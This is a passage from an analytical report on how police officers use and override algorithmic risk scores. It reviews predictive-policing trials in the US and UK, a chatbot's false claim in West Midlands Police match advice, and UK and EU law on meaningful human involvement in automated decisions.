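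*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Among cases that displayed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. If they had simply followed the displayed score, these two shares would have been the same.

They were less good at noticing scores that were too high. Inflating a score made little clear difference to how often they investigated, except among the highest scores. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those given that label by mistake, so most of the wrongly labelled families still faced an investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of miscalculated sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where judges tended to discount recommendations that were too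 high but, for violent offences, to follow those that were too low. The mistakes people catch may therefore depend on which outcome worries them more.

The workers took some account of the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%.

This comparison treats the model's corrected score as the right answer, but that score could also be wrong about a child. Some separate evidence suggests that the workers chose well. After investigating families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, but only 15% of the others. However, the same family history may have influenced the social workers, so their decisions were not a fully independent check.

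The workers were also well placed to catch this fault. They had heard the call, could see history in the original records that the model had missed, and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The result is encouraging for an offender manager who can read the file behind a score. It is less relevant to a new recruit who has only ever worked with scores, or to a model that has the right facts but draws the wrong conclusion from them.

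Workers also seem to have corrected individual cases without finding the underlying fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have found it if the screen had shown the model's inputs, although they might then have trusted that summary and stopped reading the original records.

### How to read an override rate

A supervisor cannot tell whether a team is doing well from the fact that it overrides 5% of scores. Officers may override few scores because the tool is good or because they accept whatever it displays, and they may override many because they know a lot or because they are prejudiced. The rate also depends on the rules. Spain's officers cannot lower a grade, and American officers had a policy that encouraged them to raise one group, so neither rate is a pure measure of trust and comparing them would be pointless.

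The value of overrides depends on whether officers choose the right cases. Suppose a tool grades 1,000 people as low risk in each of two units. Each unit raises 50 of them to a higher grade, and 40 of the 1,000 in each unit later commit a serious offence.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Serious offenders among the 50 raised | 10 (20%) | 2 (4%) |
| Serious offenders among the 950 left at low | 30 (3.2%) | 38 (4%) |

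Unit A's officers have useful information that is missing from the tool. Unit B's officers would have done as well by choosing names at random, and the federal probation results resemble Unit B's. A 10% ceiling on overrides would treat the two units the same. It could still prompt a review of a team's cases, but a team with good information about many people should not have to stop using that information when it reaches the limit.

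Override records can mislead when the numbers are small. If Unit B had found four serious offenders among its 50 instead of two, that would be double the tool's success rate, but random choice would produce four or more about one time in seven. A single team may need several years of records, or need to pool them with other teams' records, before anyone can judge its overrides.

A reviewer can start looking for prejudice by comparing override rates for people with the same score. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. A gap like that calls for an explanation, but officers may have had relevant facts about more people in one group. The reviewer can then compare outcomes. If the black men whom officers move up go on to offend less often than the white men they move up, the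 officers probably require less evidence to raise a black man's level. Arrest records can hide this if police watch one group more closely, so the reviewer also needs outcomes other than arrests.

Passive acceptance is harder to detect, because an officer who agrees with a score leaves the same record whether or not they thought about it. Allegheny's fault suggests a test. Forces regularly correct errors in their data, and each correction that changes a score identifies a case in which an officer saw a wrong one. A force could check how often officers in those cases acted on the wrong score when the file in front of them contradicted it.

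### What a useful log contains

The force can make these comparisons only if it has kept the right information. A useful log needs five entries for each case. The example below is invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Prior judgement | Medium risk of burglary in the next six months, recorded before opening the score |
| Output | High, 78%, with the model version, the date of the data and the inputs used |
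| Reason | Lowered to medium. In hospital since 2 June with a long recovery expected. Ward confirmed by phone. The model has no hospital data |
| Action | Two phone calls and no home visits in June. Review on 1 July |
| Later outcome | Six months on: no arrests, no reports from victims naming him, no new intelligence |

Officers have to record their own judgement before seeing the score, because otherwise nobody can distinguish an officer who agreed with the score from one who gave way to it. The VioGén debate can't be settled without this record. Making it need only take a few seconds, for example by choosing a level and writing one line.

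The log must store the output exactly as the officer saw it. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not recreate the faulty scores, so their study depended on a record of what appeared on screen. Where officers fill in the answers, the log should also keep earlier versions of the form so that a reviewer can see whether an officer changed an answer just after an unwelcome result.

The reason given for an override should include a fact, its source and date, and whether the tool already counts it. This helps reviewers distinguish a genuine broken-leg case from a second count of the same conviction. Free text alone is hard to analyse. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten had to use text-mining software to sort 3,121 overrides that officers had filed as discretionary, and found that 45% belonged under a policy heading. A short list of categories with room for an explanation would avoid most of that sorting.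 One category should be "needs more time", so that officers don't have to exaggerate someone's risk to get the hours a case requires. Reviewers could also look for patterns in the reasons. If several Allegheny workers had written that a family's history was missing from the score, someone might have found the database fault sooner.

Police detect more offences by people they watch closely. If the record includes the action police took, a reviewer can allow for this by comparing people who received similar attention. The force should decide in advance what outcome to count and for how long, and include reports from victims as well as arrests.

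The log also has to cover cases in which the officer agreed with the score, including decisions to keep someone in an IOM cohort or remove them from it. Without those cases, the overrides have no comparison group. A force with too many decisions to record in full could keep every override and a random sample of the agreements, as long as it adjusts for the sampling when it calculates rates. It should also follow a sample of people whom neither the tool nor the officer picked out, because a log of flagged cases leaves out the dangerous people whom both missed.

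Officers will fill in the log honestly only if they believe an honest mistake won't be used against them. If managers search it for someone to blame after a serious offence, officers will learn to record a prior judgement of "high" for everybody.

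## Reviews of programmes that directed officers by score

Override records can show whether officers picked the right cases, but not whether acting on those cases prevented any crime. To find that out, researchers have to follow a programme from the score to what officers did on the street. A programme can fail because the prediction picks out the wrong people or places, because commanders give officers no useful instruction about how to act on it, or because the intervention itself does no good or causes harm. Crime figures alone cannot show which of these failures occurred. Each needs a different remedy, since a more accurate model would not help an officer who has a list of names but does not know what to do with it.

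### Forecasts on patrol

In 2014 Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood evaluated the first published randomised trial of predictive policing for RAND, an American research organisation. Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran the trial for seven months in 2012. They grouped six districts by crime level and randomly chose three to use forecasts. Commanders there received maps marking each 400-foot-wide square where a statistical model had forecast at least a 40% chance of a property crime in the next month. The other three districts used ordinary maps of recent crime. Both groups could pay officers overtime to work in the places on their maps, so the trial should have isolated the value of the forecast.

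The districts acted on the forecasts differently. Commanders were supposed to agree a common approach at monthly meetings, but the meetings never took place. In two districts under one command, pairs of officers in cars that took no routine calls stopped people for minor violations, checked them for warrants and asked what they knew about local burglaries. In the third district, officers patrolled alone, kept answering calls and concentrated on drugs and truancy. The first command put in about 2,030 officer hours per district and the second about 1,170. Effort also declined in every district. Overtime fell from about 1,200 hours a month in the first three months to just over 400 in the last four, as volunteers ran short and key staff went on leave.

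Compared with the same months of the previous year, property crime fell from 357 to 318 offences per district where commanders had forecasts, and from 324 to 300 where they did not. The difference of 16 offences had a standard error of 54, so it could easily be due to chance. But the trial was unlikely to detect a real benefit, so the result is weak evidence either way. Its statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect that exists, was between 10% and 30%, when researchers normally want at least 80%. The trial could reliably detect only a fall in crime of about 30% or more.

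In the first four months, crime in the first command's districts was 35% lower than in their comparison districts, a statistically significant difference. But this figure comes from an exploratory analysis, and the two groups of districts had diverged as much at times in the previous five years. Even if the fall was real, the forecast may not have caused it. Officers who looked at newly issued maps said they already knew where the hot spots were, and the marked squares hardly changed from month to month. The officers did value the time to talk to residents. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* recommends checking how far forecast maps and hot-spot maps differ in where they send officers. It would make sense to do this before running another trial, because a trial cannot detect a difference between the maps if both send officers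 to the same streets.

A more favourable trial used the aftershock model behind PredPol. Mohler et al. (2015) report that patrols using its forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols using an analyst's predictions had no significant effect. The forecasts also predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analyst did. However, *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) notes that developers of the software co-wrote the study. The results also don't establish that patrols using the forecasts worked better than those using the analyst's predictions, because the difference between a significant and a non-significant effect may itself be due to chance.

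*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) examined what officers should do once they have a forecast. The researchers randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. For every eight-hour shift, software chose three forecast areas per district, all squares slightly bigger than a city block. One group carried on as usual. In the second, officers heard about the forecast areas at the start of their shift and went there when they could. The third and fourth groups did the same but also had a car dedicated to those areas, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. The trial covered property crime for three months in 2015 and then, with the districts reassigned, violent crime for three more.

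Districts with a marked car had 31% fewer property crimes in the forecast areas than the control districts, but the plausible range was from 73% fewer to 78% more. Briefings alone and unmarked cars showed no benefit. None of the three approaches clearly reduced violence, and the briefing and marked-car groups had more recorded violent offences, though not significantly more.

The main problem was that little crime happens in a few blocks in eight hours. Over 90 days, the five control districts together recorded 68 property crimes in the forecast areas, or about one for every seven shifts. They recorded one violent crime for every 19 shifts. With numbers this low, a large percentage change may amount to only a few incidents.

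The predictions were better than chance, since the forecast areas covered about 7% of the control districts but contained 14% of their property crime. The trial's rules probably made them less accurate. The software had to choose three squares even in quiet districts, and it varied its choices slightly because officers in another city had found it boring to keep returning to the same block. The briefing and marked-car groups had the same kind of forecast, so the contrast between them suggests that officers need dedicated time as well as information, but the results are too uncertain to establish this. The trial also didn't test sending a dedicated car to places chosen by an analyst, which might have worked just as well.

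Reviewers disagree about how to read the trial. Ratcliffe has since estimated that marked cars were associated with 3% to 8% less property crime across whole districts, though he acknowledges the statistical limits. In CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia (PA) Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)*, reviewers for the US Justice Department conclude that the experiment did not have its intended effects. They also describe the rise in violence in the briefing-only districts as statistically significant, although the original paper does not. On this evidence, a commander could reasonably try a marked car in forecast areas but would have little reason to expect much from a briefing alone.

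### A list without instructions

In March 2013, Chicago police sent district commanders a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people whom a model had identified as at high risk of becoming homicide victims. The first version of the model used only two counts for each person: how many people arrested with them later became homicide victims, and how many victims had been arrested with one of their co-arrestees. Headquarters staff then reviewed the results and used their own judgement about whom to include, so the list was not simply the 426 people with the highest scores.

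Commanders were responsible for acting on the list but received no specific guidance on how. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and attended meetings where commanders answered for crime in their areas. In more than two-thirds of the 48 presentations they observed, nobody mentioned the list. When senior officers did give advice, it included finding ways to detain listed people for longer instead of arresting them for minor offences, an odd response to a model that predicted who would be killed. In most districts the intervention amounted to more contact with listed people, and ten districts told officers to approach them only if they happened to notice them. One commander visited listed people with a representative of a non-profit organisation that coordinated services, which came much closer to protecting them.

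The researchers compared people on the list with people who were not on it, matching them on risk score, age, arrests and other factors. Over the next year, listed people were neither more nor less likely to become victims of shootings or homicides. The list also had no detectable effect on the city's homicide rate, which was already falling.

People on the list were, however, 2.88 times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate is based on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group. Police had more contact with people on the list, but the extra contact did not explain the arrests. According to the force, detectives consulted the list for possible suspects after a shooting. The list may therefore have helped them solve crimes, or it may have led them to suspect people because they were on it. The study also could not rule out that police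 attention provoked violence, because four of the nine arrest records did not give the date of the shooting.

The prediction was also a problem, because only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago in the year after police issued the list were on it. Even if officers had protected every listed person perfectly, they would have prevented only those three deaths and any killings that listed people committed. People on the list were killed at a rate of 0.7%, more than 200 times the rate among residents with no criminal record, but the group was too small to affect the city's total.

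Later versions of the model predicted better. Its developers said that 29% of the 400 people it ranked highest went on to be involved in gun violence within 18 months. But the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) described problems with how police used the scores that better predictions did not solve. By 2018 almost 400,000 people had a score, because anyone police had arrested in a four-year period received one, while someone with a gunshot wound but no arrests did not. Each score was a forecast for the following 18 months, but the force left the scores unchanged from August 2016 until January 2019, so for almost a year officers were looking at forecasts that had expired.

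Many officers misunderstood what the scores meant. One district commander estimated that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but police had confirmed only 16% as members. Two commanders knew of no formal training. Several senior officers thought the scores were used only to refer people to support services, but the force's directives also allowed their use in a programme of tougher prosecution. A referral to the programme meant to offer support could also lead to harsher charges after a later arrest. When the force ended the scheme in November 2019, no one had evaluated versions two to five.

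### Points added after the choice

Los Angeles gave its police officers a formula for scoring people, but many of them bypassed it. The person-based part of Operation LASER, which began in 2011, was meant to identify "chronic offenders" responsible for violent and gun crime. For example, analysts gave people five points each for gang membership and for being on parole or probation, and one point for every "quality police contact" in the last two years. From 2017 they also gave five points for each recent violent-crime arrest and each incident involving a gun. The 12 highest scorers in each police area went on that area's list if the commander approved.

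The Office of the Inspector General of the Los Angeles Police Commission visited eight areas for its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). In five, officers had put people on the list through verbal or other informal referrals. Staff in three areas said they then calculated points for these people so that they could enter them in the database, and two areas did not use the points system at all. Three areas included people whose only arrests were for property crime, although the programme was about violence.

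Working out the points after choosing a name is worse than openly ignoring them, because anyone reading the database would see a name and a score and assume that the score had produced the name. The same thing happened when a Dutch analyst added his own suspect to a slide beside a forecast. A supervisor cannot assess the formula or the officer's judgement if the record mixes them up.

The inspector general found that staff often had compelling reasons for adapting the programme to local needs, and did not treat every departure as a mistake. But the written instructions were too vague. They did not define a violent crime, specify how to treat arrests that led to no conviction, or explain when to remove someone who was not in custody. One passage suggested that stops should be constitutional and legal "in many situations", and the inspector general pointed out that this applies in all situations.

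How police followed up on listed people also depended on where those people lived. Two of the eight areas did not follow up, while another told patrol officers to try to contact people every day. Across the programme, most listed people had little or no contact with police, who often reported that they couldn't find them. This makes it hard to attribute to the list any general reduction in crime or all the harm that critics described.

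The best figures for LASER came from Newton, the first area to use it, where homicides fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. The organisation that reported this fall had helped to design the programme. LASER also put extra patrols in violent places, so any real effect might have come entirely from those patrols and not from the list of chronic offenders. Police chief Michel Moore suspended the chronic-offender programme in August 2018 and ended it after the review, according to MyNewsLA.

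### Home visits in Pasco County

In Pasco County, Florida, the worst failure was the intervention. The sheriff's office scored people on their criminal records, and they gained points for arrests even when prosecutors dropped the charges, according to a 2020 Tampa Bay Times investigation. Analysts then reviewed the computer's list by hand and chose the final names. The office also flagged school pupils as "at risk" for a single D grade in a semester or for being the victim of certain crimes, according to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program*.

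Deputies repeatedly went to the homes of people on the "prolific offender" list. The Institute for Justice (2021), a law firm that sued on behalf of residents, described deputies arriving unannounced and demanding to come in. If a family did not cooperate, deputies might ticket them for long grass or missing house numbers. A former deputy recalled orders to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue." According to FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*, one plaintiff, Robert Jones, said that deputies visited his home hundreds of times between May 2015 and May 2016. They arrested his teenage son 16 times and Jones six times.

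Much of this account comes from the plaintiffs and their lawyers, but some of the evidence comes from deputies. The Institute for Justice (2025) quotes an email in which one deputy said the aim was to "get them to move away or go to prison." Given that aim, a more accurate score would only have helped deputies harass people more efficiently. The visits could also make the prediction appear correct, because each arrest they led to added points to the person's score.

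The case ended in December 2024, just before the trial. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an announcement from the plaintiffs' law firm, reports that the sheriff admitted repeated constitutional violations and promised never to resume the programme. Officers may knock on an innocent person's door as any member of the public may, but that permission does not cover a campaign of visits. The sheriff's insurers' fund paid $105,000, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*. The office had told the court a year before the case ended that it was phasing out the list, but in a statement quoted in Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024), it said it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe".

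### The Gangs Violence Matrix and the argument in Britain

A different weakness of London's Gangs Violence Matrix was that people could remain under suspicion after police removed them from it. The Metropolitan Police used intelligence and records of violence to give each alleged gang member a harm score and a red, amber or green label. In November 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders. Some boroughs kept informal lists of people the force had removed, so officers could continue monitoring them. The force had also shared personal details too widely with other organisations.

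These were mostly failures of instruction and record-keeping. A harm score may sum up a young man's past correctly, but that doesn't protect him if a housing officer receives his name without learning that he was the victim of a stabbing. The regulator ordered the force to make changes. In 2022 the force settled a case brought by the campaign group Liberty and accepted that it had operated the Matrix unlawfully. It closed the Matrix in February 2024 and introduced a new tool, the Violence Harm Assessment.

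A year later Amnesty International published *Automated Racism*, which found that at least 33 UK forces had used predictive policing tools, nearly all of them to forecast where crime would happen and 11 to profile people. Amnesty argued that the tools repeat the discrimination in police records, especially records of stop and search, and called for a ban. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that forces use data to make the most of limited resources, which can mean concentrating on areas with the most reported crime, and that visible hotspot patrols deter offending.

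The reply has some support. In a review cited by Ratcliffe and colleagues, noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder were reported for 80% of police interventions in crime hot spots. But a force can patrol hot spots using an ordinary map, so this is evidence for the patrols, not for forecasts. It also doesn't justify scoring individuals, where the results from Chicago and Pasco are much more worrying. The difference between mapping places and scoring individuals also weakens Amnesty's case for banning everything. A map of reported burglaries carries very different risks from a list of alleged gang members, but a count of forces that use "predictive policing" includes both.

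### The match that never took place

In 2025 West Midlands Police made a mistake with a different sort of AI. Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November, and the force classified the match as high risk. On its advice, the local safety advisory group barred the visiting fans. The force's written assessment mentioned an earlier match in Britain between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that had never taken place.

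The reference came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI chatbot. It was a false statement about the past, which anyone could have checked in a list of fixtures. It estimated no probability and made no prediction that later events could test, so accuracy figures for the force's knife-crime model are irrelevant to it.

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined about 200 documents for its letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that the inspectorate found eight inaccuracies in the force's advice. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told MPs that the West Ham error came from a Google search and denied that the force had used AI. He corrected this in a letter on the day of the inspectorate's findings, and later stepped down. The inspectors' full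 report, described in Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*, adds that another member of the force had told them the claim came from Copilot. If the assessment had recorded a source beside each claim, the origin of the error would have been clear.

The inspectorate also found confirmation bias, which it defines as a tendency to interpret new information as confirming existing beliefs, according to Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*. The other errors fit that description. The force exaggerated the disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024 and overstated how many Dutch officers had been on duty. The National (2026) also lists a claim linking the fans to the Israeli army. Each of these made the fans sound more dangerous, which strengthened the case for banning them.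 The West Ham match is the only error these reports attribute to AI, so banning Copilot would not have solved the whole problem.

A less convenient answer would probably have received more scrutiny. If Copilot had invented a peaceful West Ham match, someone arguing for a ban would have had good reason to ring West Ham about it, and would have found the mistake within minutes. In the force Marciniak studied, officers opened the files when they were surprised, and nobody has that reason to check an error that fits what everyone already believes.

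But one case cannot prove this. Inspectors saw only the errors left in the final advice, not those that staff had caught and removed. The remaining errors would also all point the same way if staff had searched only for evidence of danger and checked none of it. A force could test the explanation by sampling old assessments and recording, for each factual claim, whether it supported the recommendation and whether anyone had traced it to its source. If staff had checked the supporting claims less often, supervisors could check those first in future.

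The same habit may be harder to correct with forecasts, because an analyst can check a fixture list to see whether a match took place but has no document that shows whether a street has a 40% chance of a burglary next month. When a forecast supports a patrol the commander already wanted, the analyst can still check the date of the data and the recent crimes behind it, just as they would if the forecast had supported a patrol somewhere else.

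## What law and police guidance require of the person who decides

A British court that reviews a police decision mostly examines how the officer reached it, not whether it turned out well. An officer who never thought about the case therefore cannot defend the decision by showing that the score was accurate or that a hunch proved right. Britain has no statute written for police risk scores. The rules come from public law (which governs how public bodies use their powers), equality and human rights law, and data protection law, which Parliament changed in 2025. All of these laws require a person to make a real decision, but they give little guidance to a sergeant who thinks a score is wrong.

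### Always following the score, or never looking at it

In *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, Oswald (2018) applies long-standing rules of English public law to decisions made with an algorithm's help. An offender manager who puts forward everybody whose score is above the threshold could break these rules, and so could one who has never opened the dashboard.

An official who has discretion must use it. A public body may adopt a general policy, but it must stay willing to listen to someone who says their case is different. Officials who follow a policy blindly are "fettering" their discretion, and those who let somebody else decide are improperly delegating it. Oswald suggests that staff who rely unthinkingly on a model could be fettering their discretion if their own organisation built it, and improperly delegating it if an outside company did. The officer who always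 follows the score is therefore at risk of a breach, even if they are free to disagree with it. Always following the score doesn't prove a breach, however, because the officer may have considered each case and agreed. The officer who never considers scores is also at some risk, because that is a blanket policy too.

Officials must also weigh relevant matters and ignore irrelevant ones. An officer who always follows the score will miss anything that the model leaves out. Oswald notes that a custody officer using Durham's HART might know about family circumstances, mental health or intelligence that the tool did not include. The tool may also predict something different from what the law requires the officer to decide. To refuse bail after charge on the ground that a suspect might offend, a custody officer needs reasonable grounds for believing that detention is necessary to prevent an offence.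 A forecast of reoffending is relevant, but a man with a high risk score might be safe to release to his sister's house in another town.

The law is less clear on whether an officer may ignore a score. In a 2020 case about Heathrow Airport, the Supreme Court held that when a statute doesn't specify what a decision-maker must consider, ignoring something is unlawful only if it was so obviously material that ignoring it was irrational. A well-tested warning that a man is likely to attack his former partner might meet that standard, but a forecast that is right once in 200 flags would be very unlikely to. Oswald points out that judges criticised the Parole Board in 2018 for not looking further into the offending of the rapist John Worboys, and suggests that courts may one day expect such inquiries to include an algorithmic assessment. If so, officers who never look at scores will face a greater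 legal risk as the tools improve.

English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but the case for giving them is strong when someone's liberty or other important rights are at stake. Where a duty exists, the reasons must be intelligible and adequate. "The score was 78%" does not explain why an officer chose a home visit over a phone call. "I went on Tuesday and he has moved to Leeds" is much better, but if the officer didn't mention a high score on the system, a reader can't tell whether the officer considered it. Oswald thinks the record should identify any disagreement between the official and the algorithm and, if the official followed the algorithm, explain why.

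Few tasking decisions reach a judge, because people rarely learn that they were on a list. Supervisors are more likely than courts to apply these tests.

### Bridges and the problem of too much discretion

A force can also leave its officers too much discretion. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. South Wales Police used it about 50 times between 2017 and 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near the cameras twice, won on three of his five grounds of appeal.

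One problem was that the force had no clear rules on whom officers could put on the watchlist or where they could use the cameras. The watchlist could include people wanted on a warrant, which is an objective test, but also "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges said this could cover anyone of interest to the police. The force's interference with privacy therefore did not meet the requirement in human rights law that it be "in accordance with the law".

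This is consistent with the rule against fettering because the two apply at different stages. The force must first define who may go on a list and for what purpose, and the officer must then consider the individual within those limits. The informal referrals to the Los Angeles list of chronic offenders would have been hard to defend on this basis. IOM's published criteria are much easier to defend, as long as staff still use the flex cohort.

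Bridges applies only partly to risk scores. The Court of Appeal accepted that more intrusive methods need more precise rules, and the facial recognition cameras captured sensitive biometric data from huge numbers of people of no interest to the police. The rules for a list drawn from conviction records might not need to be as precise. The court also found the use of the cameras proportionate, so it required better rules but did not ban the technology.

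The challenge also succeeded on the public sector equality duty. Under the Equality Act 2010, public authorities must consider how a policy might affect different groups, before they adopt it and while it is in use. Under South Wales Police's "human failsafe", two people, including at least one police officer, had to decide to act on a match before anyone approached the person. The judges held that this did not meet the duty. People also make mistakes, especially when they identify strangers, and the force had not learned from checking individual matches whether its software was biased.

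The force's evidence on bias came from one of its constables, who had reviewed 290 alerts. The software was wrong in 66% of the alerts for men and 82% of those for women, though a number of the women's false alerts involved two faces that the system easily confused with others. He saw no bias, but he did not know the race or sex of the people who had passed the cameras without setting off an alert, so he could not compare how often the system wrongly flagged each group. The manufacturer would not release details of its training data. The judges accepted that it might have good commercial reasons, but the force could not delegate its duty to the manufacturer.

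There was no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the force broke the law by not taking reasonable steps to find out. The judges said these checks were, if anything, more important while the software was being trialled. The same reasoning would apply to a risk score, so the force would still have to find out whether the score treats some groups worse than others, even if an offender manager reads every file carefully.

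### "Meaningful human involvement" in police data law

Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 applies when police process personal data to prevent or investigate crime. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Part 3's rules on automated decisions, and the new rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Police can now generally make significant decisions by solely automated means if they provide safeguards. Previously, they could do so only if a law required or authorised it.

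The new rules cover a decision only if it is "significant", meaning that it has an adverse legal effect on the person or a similarly significant adverse effect, and only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. If a decision meets both conditions, the force must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A force can skip these steps where necessary to avoid prejudicing the prevention or investigation of crime, but the decision must then be reconsidered, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

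The rules are stricter when the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Police then need the person's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the automated decision. This could affect the West Midlands harm score, which counts intelligence about alcohol addiction, because the rules cover any automated processing, including adding up points.

Many tasking decisions are probably not significant in this sense. Sending a patrol to a square kilometre is not a decision about a person, and a single friendly visit may have little effect on the person visited. Putting someone on a scheme they must engage with or risk returning to prison is much more likely to be significant.

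The Act does not define meaningful involvement, although ministers can make regulations on what counts. The fullest explanation is in draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on the UK GDPR, the general data protection law. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) states that the reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, be able to influence it, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take account of the relevant data. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because no human is involved in the unchecked decisions. The organisation should also record how the person was involved.

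An officer who approves 300 names in an hour spends an average of 12 seconds on each, which is too short to weigh the relevant data. That officer may still fail this test despite having every necessary power. A rule like Spain's, which lets officers raise a VioGén grade but not lower it, would also be hard to reconcile with the requirement that the officer have authority to change the decision. These rules don't cover purely human decisions, however bad, so they don't apply to an officer who never opens the dashboard.

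People below the threshold are a harder case because, if staff review only the names above it, the software alone has ruled them out. This does not harm a possible offender, but it could have a significant adverse effect on a victim if the list determines who gets specialist support. Under the ICO's draft, designing the system does not count as human involvement, so a force could not rely on its analysts having chosen the threshold.

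Police cannot adopt the draft wholesale, because ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) refers forces to a separate guide for law enforcement. In July 2026 that guide, ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, still set out the old prohibition, under a notice that it was being reviewed. It remains useful for its description of a proper review, in which someone with the authority and competence to change the decision should analyse it carefully, using all the available inputs and outputs. The test of meaningful involvement has the same wording in both laws, so the draft is a reasonable guide to how the ICO would read the police version.

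A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making should eventually help. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Act (Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making)* (2026) records that regulations requiring the ICO to write the code came into force on 12 May 2026. The ICO was still preparing it in August, according to a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

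### When the score itself is the decision

The European Union's highest court (the CJEU) has gone further and held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency that produced the score. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

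The judges held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, they relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If calculating the score did not count as a decision, people could be left without legal protection, because the agency would say it had decided nothing and the lender would not know how the score was calculated. The Hamburg data protection authority (2023) said the reasoning would apply to many AI systems.

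The argument might apply to police. If an IOM team admitted nearly everyone above probation's OGRS cut-off without further thought, a lawyer for one of those admitted could argue that the calculation had determined the outcome and the meeting was a formality.

The SCHUFA ruling interprets the EU's general data protection regulation in a case about credit, whereas a separate directive covers police data. The directive's rule on automated decisions has similar wording, so EU judges could extend the reasoning to it, but this judgment did not. British courts may take EU rulings made after 2020 into account but are not bound by them. Parliament has also now written its own test, and a British judge would start with that. In a British court, SCHUFA would be most useful for arguing how much reliance on a profile is too much.

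The ruling also depends on what people do with the score. A force that wanted to show it did not draw strongly on a score would need records of cases where staff considered the score and decided otherwise. If staff very rarely overrode the score, the force would have to explain why.

### The EU's ban on predicting crime from a profile

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act (2024) has banned the use of AI systems to assess a person's risk of committing a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

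This exception applies only when police already have facts linking a person to a crime. If detectives have camera footage and a fingerprint linking a man to a burglary, they may use AI to help assess the evidence. An officer's approval does not make it lawful to start with a model that flags him because of his age, address and debts, since the approval adds no facts linking him to the burglary.

How the ban applies to a model based on criminal records is less clear. Past convictions are verifiable facts, but they are not evidence that the person is involved in a crime now. The Act's list of high-risk systems, which are legal but regulated, includes tools that assess the risk of reoffending "not solely" from profiling and tools that assess past criminal behaviour. Legislators therefore do not seem to have intended to ban every tool that uses convictions. The ban generally does not cover forecasts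 about places, so Dutch police can keep their burglary maps. A simple points total with weights chosen by people may not count as AI.

The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The organisation using it must give them training, authority and support. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for police risk tools, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). As of December 2026, EU police are therefore subject to the ban but not yet to the oversight duties.

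None of this binds British forces. A company selling the same tool in both markets might still build in the controls the EU will require, such as an easy way to reject a result.

### What police guidance says about disagreement

The College of Policing's risk principles cover all decisions, whether or not a computer is used. Kent and colleagues summarise them as requiring decisions to be proportionate, defensible, informed, recorded and regularly reviewed. Oswald notes that, under the principles, reviewers should also judge a decision by whether it was reasonable in the circumstances at the time. If it was, the person who made it "should not be blamed for a poor outcome". This should reassure an inspector who is afraid to set aside a high score, but only if the inspector believes managers will follow this rule after a murder.

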